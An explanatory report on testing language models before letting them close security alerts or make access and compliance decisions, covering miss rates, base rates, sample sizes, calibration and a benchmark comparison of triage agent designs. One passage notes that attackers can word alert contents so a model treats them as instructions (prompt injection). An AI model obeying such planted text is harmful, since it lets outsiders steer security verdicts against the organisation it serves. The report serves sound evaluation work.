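# Auditing and evaluating language models before trusting them with security decisions

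## What does it mean to trust a language model with a security decision?

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to reply to the text they receive. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Organisations now use them in cybersecurity, to keep attackers out of computer systems and find the ones who get in. A draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose security guidance many organisations follow, includes AI-enabled defence as one of its three focus areas (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, 2025).

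Much of this work consists of security decisions, which are choices that change what an organisation investigates, allows, blocks or declares compliant. For example, someone decides that an alarm is harmless, that an employee may keep access to the payments system, or that a software flaw can wait until next month. Trusting a language model with such a decision means letting its output wholly or almost wholly determine the choice before anyone knows whether the output is right.

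Suppose a bank receives 10,000 security alerts a day, about 10 of them from real attacks, and wants a language model to close the harmless ones without human review. The bank would be the deployer, and the outside company that sells it the system would be the provider. These figures are illustrative, but their order of magnitude is realistic. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) reports that large operations receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, with only a negligible fraction tied to confirmed break-ins. Banks are under particular pressure to get this right because US and European regulators are scrutinising their use of AI agents (Ofonagoro, *Banks Are Embracing AI*, 2026).

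### How a model gets from an alert to a verdict

An alert is a message from detection software that some activity matched a rule. Security teams write many of these rules broadly, so legitimate activity also triggers them. The security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. In alert triage, an analyst on this team decides whether to close each alert or escalate it for deeper investigation. Most of the effort goes into collecting context, such as who uses the machine, what else it did that hour and whether the same thing happens every night.

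A language model can also do the collecting. The system gives it the alert and a set of instructions. The model can then request a search through one of its tools, which are ready-made functions for querying logs and other records. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the result, and the model either requests another search or writes a verdict with reasons. People call a model that works in this loop an agent. In the test environment that Tsegai and colleagues built, agents could pull up related alerts, follow a user name or network address through the logs, count how often an event occurred and look up which machine was involved. Each investigation ended in "escalate" or "dismiss", with a justification.

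One of their cases shows how much a decision can depend on interpretation, because two instances of a model gave fluent but opposite explanations of the same seven log lines. An alert had reported a successful login to a mail account, and the logs showed seven such logins in three minutes, all from one internal address. The first instance suspected an attack because the logins were too close together for a person at a keyboard. A second instance, assigned to challenge the first, pointed out that there were no failed attempts and no logins from outside the network, which fits a mail program reconnecting. A third instance weighed both explanations and correctly closed the alert.

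Without the searches, a model may have almost no evidence for judging an alert. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), researchers first gave several models only the alert text and a short overview of the data, and every model labelled the malicious cases benign. Local knowledge also matters. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, an interview study with 25 practitioners by Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), one manager described a model that kept flagging the organisation's nightly backups as data theft. Large encrypted transfers at night look like theft to anyone who doesn't know about the backup schedule.

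### Four uses

Alert triage is one of four recurring uses of language models in security work. In each, the model receives material and returns a verdict with reasons.

In access control, the model decides whether a person or program may use a resource. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested this on smartphone permissions in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* Their models received the name of the app, the resource it wanted, the situation and sometimes a short statement of the user's preferences, and returned a decision with a reason. The models made the same choice as most participants in up to 86% of tasks. Companies make similar decisions when they periodically review who still needs which access. Microsoft built an Access Review Agent for these reviews, which used signals such as whether the person had signed in or had left the company to recommend approval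 or denial. A fixed scoring formula produced the recommendation and the language model wrote the justification afterwards, so a reviewer who found the justification convincing was judging the formula's recommendation by the model's prose. After customer feedback, Microsoft decided not to release the agent generally and set 27 March 2026 as the end of its public preview.

Ranking vulnerabilities means deciding which software flaws to fix first. This is necessary because scanners in a large organisation tend to list more flaws than the staff can repair. A model can read the description of each flaw, check what the affected system does and assign a priority. Models also search code for new flaws, which adds to the list.

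In a compliance assessment, the model receives a requirement and some evidence. The requirement might be that the bank removes a departing employee's access within one day, and the evidence might be a list of departures and an access log. The model decides whether the bank meets the requirement, does not meet it, or has insufficient evidence either way.

In all four uses, mistakes are easier to notice when the model is too cautious than when it is too lenient. People usually find out about excessive caution because someone has to review the alert or an employee complains about losing access. When the model is too lenient, there may be no sign of the mistake. A closed alert may get no further review, a flaw wrongly given a low priority stays open, and a wrong "compliant" verdict leaves the weakness in place while the record shows no problem. For this reason, most of the practitioners whom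 Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted models to err towards false alarms.

### Three degrees of authority

How much this matters depends on how the model's verdict is used. The model can inform a person, recommend a decision that people normally follow, or act alone.

The mildest form of trust is using a model to inform a person's decision. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, summarises a study of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts put to GPT-4 over ten months. In 31% of the queries, the largest group, analysts asked what a command does, and in another 22% they asked for help with writing or editing. A wrong answer could mislead the analysts, but they still had to reach their own verdicts.

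At the other end, products already on sale act alone, with the authority that the bank wants to grant. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent starts when a supported alert appears. If it classifies the alert as a false alarm, it marks the alert as resolved and records an explanation. If it finds a real threat, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. The function is generally available for emails that users report as suspicious, and in preview for some cloud and identity alerts.

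*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) uses a finer scale of five levels, which separates systems that wait for approval of critical actions from those that involve an analyst only in exceptional cases. Authority can also depend on a setting. Microsoft lets customers choose whether another of its agents creates access policies automatically in a trial mode called report-only or waits for an administrator to review each one. Two organisations can therefore give the same software different amounts of authority, and evidence gathered under one setting does not automatically apply to the other.

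The hard case is a model that only recommends, while a person formally decides. Suppose the bank gives up on automatic closure and asks its analysts to confirm each alert the model recommends closing. At 30 seconds each, nearly 10,000 confirmations a day would take about 83 hours, the full shifts of ten analysts. The analysts would be under obvious pressure to click through without checking. A manager in the study by Thurner and colleagues said that the tool works, people start to trust it, and "they skip the review, because it's easier". After enough skipped reviews, the model is making the decisions, though nobody approved that. This habit can form without a language model. When Microsoft announced its agent for access reviews, it described such reviews as often a checkbox exercise in which people rubber-stamp long lists.

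Field evidence is harder to interpret than the anecdotes suggest. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in the security operations centre of a large university, where they built an assistant that investigated alerts and drafted reports. The analysts still made the final decision and were responsible for it. In more than 90% of cases, they reused the assistant's output in the report that closed the alert. This reuse does not prove carelessness, since the researchers had designed the output to be easy to check, and experienced analysts chose freely when to use it. But one would expect a high rate of agreement both from a good assistant with attentive reviewers and from a poor one with inattentive reviewers. Researchers can distinguish the two only by looking at cases where the assistant is wrong.

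In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) faced the same question about credit scores. The German credit agency SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The referring court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself a decision when the score plays a determining role. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection. The agency would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could give none because it did not know how the score was produced. The ruling interprets a rule on automated decisions about individuals, so it does not by itself apply to an alert about a server. Its test is still useful for security work, because it places the decision at the step that determines the outcome, even if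 someone else gives final approval.

### Why ordinary software testing falls short

A conventional software test feeds a program a fixed input and checks for the expected output. A program that passes should keep passing unless someone changes the code or the environment it runs in. A language model can pass a test and later fail it without any such change.

Part of the variation is deliberate, since models usually pick their words with some randomness. Developers can turn the randomness down to zero, which reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a model at that setting to classify 200 add-ons for AI agents, and 11 of them changed category between runs. The study attributes this to tiny rounding differences in the hardware and possible changes in how the provider serves the model. Rewording the instructions changed the category of 18. In *MARS*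 (2026), a study of malware analysis, repeated runs on malicious samples gave exactly the same label 91.8% of the time and agreed on whether to raise an alert 98.0% of the time. If 2% of verdicts also flipped at the bank, the outcome of 200 alerts a day would depend on the run.

Some findings also vary more than others between runs. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test by a security vendor, ran models five times over the same code. Of the flaws the models reported, 85% of those also reported by the vendor's own scanner appeared in every run, compared with only 14% of the additional flaws, half of which appeared just once. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found no model that gave consistent results across three identical runs, and recommends running such a task several times. Repetition is necessary, but consistency alone is worth little. In the experiment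 with bare alerts described earlier, one model was perfectly consistent but useless because it returned "benign" for every input.

A bank that uses a model through a provider's online service may find that the provider has replaced or updated it. The choice of model can greatly affect the results. Tsegai and colleagues ran one triage design with five different models and obtained scores from 0.098 to 0.952 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards catching attacks and penalises false alarms. The best of the five was far smaller than two of those it beat, so a bigger model won't necessarily do better. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) changed the model behind a detector of malicious add-ons, and its score on one dataset rose from 0.16 to 0.79. Both studies compare different models. A routine update of one model will probably change the results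 less, but the bank would have to measure how much less.

Finally, the input may come from the attacker. Alerts contain email subjects, file names and web addresses that outsiders write, and an attacker can word them so that the model treats them as instructions, a technique called prompt injection. Groschupp and colleagues assumed that no app would try this, so their 86% applies to honest requests. Past alerts have a similar limit as test material, because the people who caused them may never have tried to fool a language model.

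### Evaluation, audit, certification and accountability

Evaluation means measuring how a system performs on defined tasks. The bank could replay old alerts whose true cause it knows and count how many real attacks the model wrongly dismisses. The results depend heavily on what the evaluator scores. The security software company Elastic staged an intrusion in a live system and gave each model the same 21 requests and the same tools. It graded each model's searches as well as its final answer, because some models gave a verdict on a suspicious file without looking it up. An answer without the necessary searches could earn at most 6 points out of 10. This is a sensible way for a vendor to compare models, but the bank cannot use 21 requests about a single incident to estimate how many attacks in a thousand a model would miss.

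An audit is an examination of evidence against stated criteria that ends in a conclusion others can rely on. Evaluation results can be part of that evidence. An auditor at the bank might ask whether the tests covered the version now in use, who approved the results, and whether someone could reconstruct a closed alert from the records. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that an organisation or product meets a standard. Many certificates are for management-system standards, which cover how an organisation runs its processes. The bank's provider could hold such a certificate in good faith even if its model closed the alerts for three of the day's ten real attacks, because the certificate doesn't include a measured error rate for the model.

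Accountability also requires a named party to explain the decision and bear its consequences. Under the EU's data protection law, which the CJEU quotes in its judgment, whoever controls the processing of personal data is responsible for following the rules and must be able to demonstrate that they do. Security teams often have no equivalent answer to who is responsible when a model makes a mistake. A security chief interviewed by Thurner and colleagues wondered whether it would be the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the vendor.

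System records can make it harder still to tell who is responsible for a decision. Microsoft's agent for access reviews saved each final decision under the human reviewer's identity, however much the agent's recommendation had shaped it, so the person on record may have done little more than agree. Microsoft's triage agent assigns alerts to itself and works under its own identity. Software cannot answer to a regulator or compensate a customer, so the bank would have to name someone who can before the model closes its first alert.

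## What must a test show before the model may close an alert?

The person responsible for the bank's model will want to know how many alerts from real attacks it would close and how much work it would leave for the analysts. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is nearly useless here. Only 10 of the bank's 10,000 daily alerts come from real attacks, so a program that closed every alert unread would be 99.9% accurate.

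### Measuring the two kinds of mistake

In triage, a model can close an alert about a real attack or escalate a harmless event, and a test needs to report a separate rate for each mistake. Published tests also tend to report precision and F1, which mix the two.

- Miss rate = real attacks closed ÷ all real attacks
- False-alarm rate = harmless alerts escalated ÷ all harmless alerts
- Precision = real attacks escalated ÷ all alerts escalated
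- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), where recall is 1 minus the miss rate

The best system that Tsegai and colleagues ran on ALERT-BENCH, their replay of recorded company logs, provides realistic error rates. It closed 7 of 225 attack alerts and escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless ones. The table applies these rates to the bank, assuming for simplicity that each of its ten real alerts comes from a different attack. The bank's column and all later figures about the bank are calculations.

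| | ALERT-BENCH test | The bank, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,247 | 10,000 |
| Alerts from real attacks (base rate) | 225 (18%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Real attacks closed | 7 | 0.31 |
| Harmless alerts escalated | 12 | 117 |
| Miss rate | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Precision | 94.8% | 7.6% |
| F1 | 0.958 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.8% |

The bank would close about 0.3 real attacks a day, or 110 a year, and its analysts would receive 117 false alarms a day. Fewer than 8% of the escalated alerts would be real, compared with 95% in the test. The model makes mistakes at the same rates in both columns, but precision and F1 fall sharply because the bank has 999 harmless alerts for every real one, and the 1.2% of harmless alerts that the model escalates far outnumber the attacks. An F1 score from a test in which almost a fifth of alerts are attacks is therefore of very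 little use to the bank. Accuracy barely changes, and by that measure the model still does worse than the program that closes everything.

With b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the general relation is:

precision = b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this formula, an application of Bayes' theorem, to the software that raises alerts. Its hypothetical site produced a million log records a day, 20 of them traces of an intrusion. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every trace could raise a false alarm on at most one record in 100,000. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such a system, and he expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring them all.

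He also asked how often the absence of an alarm means that nothing is wrong, and saw no cause for concern, since almost every record is harmless anyway. The bank should be concerned. About 99.997% of the alerts its model closes would be harmless, but that figure would be 99.9% even if the model closed every alert. The remaining 0.003% are the 110 attacks it would miss each year.

A miss rate is also not enough on its own, because two systems with similar miss rates can leave very different amounts of work. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an investigation agent built at Amazon Web Services. The agent missed 14 of 475 attacks, or 2.9%, but escalated 85 of 319 harmless cases, or 27%. At the bank, that false-alarm rate would mean about 2,660 false escalations a day instead of 117. The two tests used different cases, so this comparison does not rank the systems.

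The base rate needs measuring, and the bank's 0.1% may be too high. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reports 24,000 to 134,000 network alerts a day at the security operations centre of a US supercomputing institute, of which only 0.01% could be linked to successful attacks. At that base rate, fewer than one in a hundred of the bank's escalations would be real. But the base rate depends heavily on what counts as an attack. At least another 27% of the alerts came from failed attempts, so an evaluator who labels those as attacks has a base rate above a quarter and is measuring a much easier task.

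### How many attacks are enough?

A miss rate from a test is an estimate, and its uncertainty depends on the number of attacks in the test. Adding harmless alerts does not reduce that uncertainty.

The simplest case is a test with no misses. A model with a true miss rate of p catches all n unrelated attacks in a test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is below 5%, the evaluator can rule out a miss rate that high with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound on the miss rate of roughly 3/n.

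Catching all 100 attacks in a test shows only that the model's miss rate is below about 3%. To show a rate below 1%, the bank needs 299 attacks without a miss, and for a rate below 0.1% it needs 2,995. If it allows one miss, it needs 473 attacks to show a rate below 1%. The bank has to choose the number of attacks beforehand, because an evaluator who keeps adding attacks until the result looks good will sooner or later pass a bad model.

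Some published tests are far too small to justify letting a model close alerts. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 35 alerts from one dataset, and only five of those alerts came from attacks. Every model caught four of the five, so their accuracy, which ranged from 51% to 97%, differed only because of false alarms. With one miss in five, a model's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 62%. On a second dataset, with 50 attack alerts and 50 harmless ones, one model missed no attacks, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%.

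The bank's example rate comes from 7 misses in 225, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.5% to 6.3% under the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions that still works when the count is small. The bank should therefore read "some 110 missed attacks a year" as somewhere between 55 and 230. This range does not include any uncertainty about whether the test resembles conditions at the bank.

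Most organisations cannot collect 299 attacks from their own history. The supercomputing institute had 11 successful attacks in about four years, and at that rate it would need more than a century. The alternative is to stage attacks. Begimher and colleagues took 129 patterns from past incidents, replayed them in purpose-built cloud environments and had a language model write variations. Security engineers reviewed the variations and rejected about 15% because they were unrealistic or lacked evidence to find. This produced 794 cases, including the harmless ones, but many of the cases are close variants of one another.

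### Related attacks count for less

The 3/n rule assumes that the attacks are independent. If the model misses one password-guessing attack because it misreads a certain log format, it will probably miss the next ten in that format too, so testing it on ten such attacks provides little more information than testing it on one.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a model's score on maths problems varies when many of the problems are generated from the same template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. With ten templates, the usual 95% interval, which ignores the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

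Statisticians express the loss as a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

Here k is the number of cases from each source, and ρ is the correlation between results on cases from the same source. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases. Suppose the bank tests 300 attack alerts from 30 intrusions, ten from each, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 2.8, so the 300 alerts are equivalent to about 107 independent ones. If the model misses none of them, the test shows a miss rate below 2.8%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent alerts would show.

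The 0.2 is an assumption, and the right value could be very different. Qiu found 0.74 for maths problems from one template but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from one software project. The bank would have to estimate its own value from earlier tests that cover many intrusions. A test concentrated on a few intrusions can't provide that estimate, and a test with a single source leaves nothing to compare.

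The 225 attack alerts behind the example rate have this problem because they all came from one four-day campaign. The interval of 1.5% to 6.3% is too narrow, and nobody can calculate from those alerts by how much. Tsegai and colleagues also ran the system on a second recorded campaign, where it missed 1 of 20 attack alerts. That is mildly reassuring, but the evidence still comes from only two campaigns.

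An evaluator normally tunes a system on one set of cases and measures it on another. Related cases can also spoil the test if they appear in both sets. Qiu first separated the sets within each difficulty level, then discovered that most of the original questions behind the tuning set were also behind test cases at another level. If the bank split old alerts at random, alerts from one intrusion would end up in both sets, and the model would look better than it is. The bank should keep all the alerts from an intrusion in the same set.

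### Which attacks are in the test?

Even a large number of independent attacks is of little use if they are the wrong kinds. Of the 225 attack alerts in the example, 220 came from an intruder scanning a web server for hidden pages or weak spots. The system missed 3 of these, or 1.4%. It missed 4 of the other 5: all 3 alerts from a scan for running services and 1 of the 2 in which the intruder gained administrator rights. Tsegai and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion from such small groups. But the overall miss rate of 3.1% was measured almost entirely on web scanning, and a bank has more to fear from an intruder with administrator rights.

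Begimher and colleagues had enough cases to compare types of attack. Their agent missed 0.7% of brute-force attacks, which guess passwords until one works, and 6.0% of attacks that exploited misconfigured systems. The overall miss rate of 2.9% depends on the mix of attacks in their test. An organisation with a different mix would get a different average from the same agent, so it needs the rate for each type and the number of cases behind it. If the bank wants to claim a miss rate below 1% for each type, it needs 299 cases of each with no misses. Few organisations could collect that many. The bank could instead let the model close only the types of alert for which it has this evidence.

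Triage tests also cannot measure how many attacks produce no alert. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues studied at the supercomputing institute, 4 could not be detected from the network alerts. A bank that treats the triage model's miss rate as the share of all attacks it will overlook will therefore underestimate that share.

### Setting the threshold by cost

An evaluator can usually reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. If the model gives each alert a probability of being an attack, the bank can choose a threshold and escalate every alert at or above it. A lower threshold means fewer missed attacks and more false alarms.

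Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, derive the threshold from the cost of each mistake. Take an alert that is an attack with probability p. Closing it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed attack. Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Escalation is the cheaper choice when p is at least:

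cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Ten to one seems far too low for a bank. If a false alarm costs €20 in analyst time and a missed attack costs €200,000 on average, the threshold falls to about 0.01%, a tenth of the bank's base rate. The model should then close an alert only if the evidence makes it at most a tenth as likely as the average alert to be an attack. If the model has learned nothing about an alert, it should escalate, because the probability of an attack is still at the base rate, well above the threshold.

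The same reasoning shows whether automatic closure is worthwhile. Compared with analysts who check every alert and never err, the example model saves about 9,870 needless reviews a day and adds 0.31 missed attacks. If a false alarm costs €20, automation is worthwhile as long as a missed attack costs less than about €635,000, or about 32,000 times as much. If the miss rate is 6.3%, the upper end of the interval, that break-even cost drops to about €315,000. The decision to automate can therefore depend on uncertainty about the miss rate, which a larger test would reduce.

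Begimher and colleagues put the miss rate of experienced analysts at 10% to 15% under time pressure. A model with a miss rate of 3.1% does not necessarily make the bank more secure, because analysts still handle whatever the model escalates, and its misses add to theirs. The bank gains security only if cutting the analysts' load from 10,000 alerts a day to 127 lets them catch enough additional attacks to offset the model's misses, and a test of the model alone cannot establish that.

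Average costs also hide the rare attack that could ruin the bank. One remedy is to set different costs for different systems. An alert about the payments system would then have a much lower threshold than one about a meeting-room display, and the bank might decide never to let the model close payments alerts.

### Does 95% mean 95%?

A threshold works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the alerts given a 5% probability of being an attack turn out to be attacks. Language models readily attach probabilities to their verdicts, but these are not guaranteed to be calibrated. In the case of the seven mail logins described earlier, the first instance of the model wrongly judged the logins to be an attack, with a confidence of 0.95. One such error proves little, since a calibrated model would be wrong in about one in 20 verdicts at that confidence. To test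 calibration, the evaluator has to group many verdicts by stated confidence and compare that confidence with the share of verdicts in each group that were correct.

If a model's stated probabilities are wrong in a consistent way, the evaluator can correct them by fitting a curve from stated to observed frequencies. Chowdhury and Tanvir did this for two conventional classifiers on recorded network traffic. In their simulation, using calibrated probabilities with the cost-based threshold led to far lower losses than using raw ones. The comparison overstates the benefit, because they assumed that people shown raw probabilities would escalate only at 0.7 or above, which guarantees more misses. The formula applies to any system that gives probabilities, but they did not test a language model, so their results are little evidence of how well a language model's stated confidence can be corrected.

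A correction made on test data also depends on the base rate. Suppose an alert has a calibrated 50% probability of being an attack in a test where 18% of alerts are attacks. At the bank, where only 0.1% of alerts are attacks, the same evidence implies a probability of only about 0.5%. This assumes that attacks and harmless events look the same in both places, which is doubtful.

The hardest part is checking calibration at the low probabilities that lead the model to close an alert. To show that fewer than 0.01% of the alerts rated below 0.01% are attacks, the bank would need about 30,000 such alerts with no attacks among them, by the same 3/n rule as before. A bank that cannot do this should use the probabilities only to rank alerts, choose a cut-off on one set of attacks, and measure the miss rate at that cut-off on another set.

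### Asking the same question again

The previous section described models that change their verdicts between identical runs. A large recent test offers evaluators a way to measure this. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered each question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would be right all 16 times if it answered each of a family's four questions four times.

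The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter consistency measure. If a model answers a question correctly in five of six tries, it scores 83% on single tries, but four answers drawn at random from those six are all correct only a third of the time. Small gaps between models widen for the same reason. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

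If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would be right on all 16 attempts only about 60% of the time. The best models did much better, so their errors must be concentrated on particular questions. Kelly and colleagues found that, across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time and half from inconsistent answers. Running a model several times and taking the majority verdict can help with inconsistent answers, but not with errors the model always makes.

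The 86% is not an estimate for security alerts, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, more than half of the questions include a picture, and the models had no tools. Misread pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers, while alerts are mostly text. The bank can still follow the same procedure by running each test attack several times, varying details that should not matter, such as machine names and the wording of the instructions, and reporting how many attacks the model catches in every run.

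In daily use each alert would normally get one verdict, so the average miss rate still determines how many attacks the bank misses. Repeating the test shows how far the score from a single run might be off. Begimher and colleagues ran their agent ten times over two weeks, and its scores had standard deviations of 1 to 3 percentage points, which is large relative to a miss rate of 2.9%. However, ten runs over the same 475 attacks still cover only 475 attacks, so the evaluator must not calculate the error bounds as if there were 4,750.

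### What the test report has to state

Readers can interpret a miss rate only if they know the conditions under which the evaluator measured it. The invented entries below show the level of detail that would let someone outside the project judge a reported miss rate.

| Claim | What the bank might write |
|---|---|
| Task | The model closes or escalates login, email and web-server alerts without review. An attack is an intrusion that succeeded; failed attempts have their own results. |
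| Population | 400 staged attacks from 400 separate intrusions, listed by type, and 20,000 harmless alerts from the bank's own logs. The expected base rate in use is 0.1%. |
| Threshold | The system escalates every alert at or above a cut-off chosen on other intrusions before the test. The costs behind the choice are listed. |
| Error bounds | No misses in 400 attacks, so a miss rate below 0.75% with 95% confidence. 240 false alarms, a rate of 1.1% to 1.4%. Results by attack type and across five repeated runs follow. |
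| Configuration | Exact model version, reasoning setting, instructions, search tools and the logs they can reach. |

The last row is easy to neglect because it doesn't look like a result. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, switching GPT-6.2 Astra from its highest reasoning setting to a low one cut its consistency score from 92% to 74%. A bank that tests at the highest setting and then runs 10,000 alerts a day at a low one has not tested the system it is using. Even if the bank tests the configuration it will use, next year's attacks may not resemble the staged ones, and the bank can find out only by sampling closed alerts after approval.

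## How well do language models make security decisions in tests?

Some language models have caught every attack in a published test, while others have closed every one as harmless. The outcome depends on the model, the evidence it can reach and how the surrounding software organises the investigation. The organisation alone can make a large difference. In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues compared six systems that used the same model and search tools on the same 1,247 alerts. The best system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, which is the miss rate used in the bank example, and the other five missed between 40.4% and 70.2%.

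### Five designs built on one model

The ALERT-BENCH test replayed four days of recorded logs through Wazuh, a system that collects logs, raises alerts and lets analysts search both. An agent received one alert at a time and no other evidence, so it had to decide what to search for and when to stop. The right answers came from annotations in the original recording, which the agents could not see. The test covered five common agent designs, all running on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

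| Design | How it reaches a verdict | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it | 51.1% |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes checking questions, answers them and revises its verdict | 70.2% |

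The rates for Self-Refine and ReAct follow from other figures in the paper.

Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, missed the fewest attacks and used the fewest tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. It used about 5,000 tokens per alert, compared with 33,000 for Chain-of-Verification. It would still close four of the bank's ten real alerts every day. Voting did not help: a single ReAct investigation missed 116 of the 225 attack alerts, and a majority vote of three investigations missed 122.

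The designs missed different attacks. Of the 225 attacks, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five designs. If the bank ran all five and escalated whenever any one of them did, the miss rate would fall to 11.6%, but the false-alarm rate would be 14%, or about 1,400 needless escalations a day.

### Why the agents closed real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues also analysed the transcripts of all 6,235 investigations. In many of the missed attacks, the agent had treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing was wrong. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, but only 30.3% when at least one did.

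An empty result shows only that one search found nothing, but even the best system treated such a result as grounds for closing an alert. In a second recorded campaign, it searched for the exact web path named in the alert. The intruder had tried that path only once while working through a long list, so the search returned only the original alert, and the system closed it. A search for the intruder's network address would probably have found the attempts at the other paths.

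This shortcut is hard to notice in daily use because it usually gives the right answer. Across the five designs, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks. At the bank, where only one alert in a thousand is real, the shortcut would appear to make almost no mistakes.

Empty searches may not have caused all 211 misses, since some attacks may leave few traces and be hard to judge for that reason. But on the 120 attack alerts for which both Direct-Prompt and ReAct found records, they escalated similar numbers, 85 and 79 respectively. This suggests that ReAct did worse overall mainly because its searches more often found no records.

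Having the agent check its own work made its decisions less accurate. During its review stage, Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 errors and reversing 79 correct decisions. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 errors and reversed 132 correct decisions. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification more often turned escalations into dismissals, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67.

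In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent found no new record and only reinterpreted what it already had. A vendor's assurance that its agent reviews its own verdicts is therefore worth little unless the vendor can show how many wrong verdicts the review corrected and how many correct ones it made wrong.

The agents also did not require stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, even though closing an alert ends the investigation and so should require more. The number of searches before the two verdicts differed by at most 25%, and four of the five designs made fewer searches that returned records before closing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 such searches before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one.

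### How AIDA reaches a verdict

Tsegai and colleagues designed their own system, AIDA, to correct these three faults. It gives separate roles to three instances of the model and keeps every search result, proposal and objection in a shared record that no instance can overwrite.

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches. Ordinary software runs them and notes whether each one returned records, returned nothing or failed.
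2. The Strategist commits to a proposed verdict and cites the evidence for it.
3. The Adversary checks the proposal against the evidence without seeing the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the proposal or that a specific piece of evidence is missing.
4. The Judge weighs the proposal and the objection against the evidence. It either decides or names the missing evidence and orders another round, up to a limit of three rounds.

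The Judge applies a stricter standard to closing an alert than to escalating it. It can escalate if there is concrete evidence of malicious activity. It can close the alert only if there is a positive reason to consider the activity harmless, or if the investigation is complete enough to justify closing. The seven mail logins described earlier went through this procedure.

AIDA, the system with the 3.1% miss rate at the bank, sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. Three of the seven attack alerts it missed came from log lines that were identical to lines from harmless activity except for the time and a process number, so no system could have classified them from the line alone.

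The researchers' experiment on 300 of the alerts suggests that the argument between the Adversary and the Judge is not the reason for the low miss rate. The counts below follow from the rates they report.

| Roles in use | Attack alerts missed (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
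| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed no more attacks than the full system. On the full set of 1,247 alerts, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing an alert that the Strategist had chosen to escalate, so it never caught an attack that the Strategist had missed. The other two roles therefore seem to reduce false alarms, while most of the fall in the miss rate probably comes from the Strategist's instructions or from the way the system records evidence. The paper has no experiment that separates these two possible causes.

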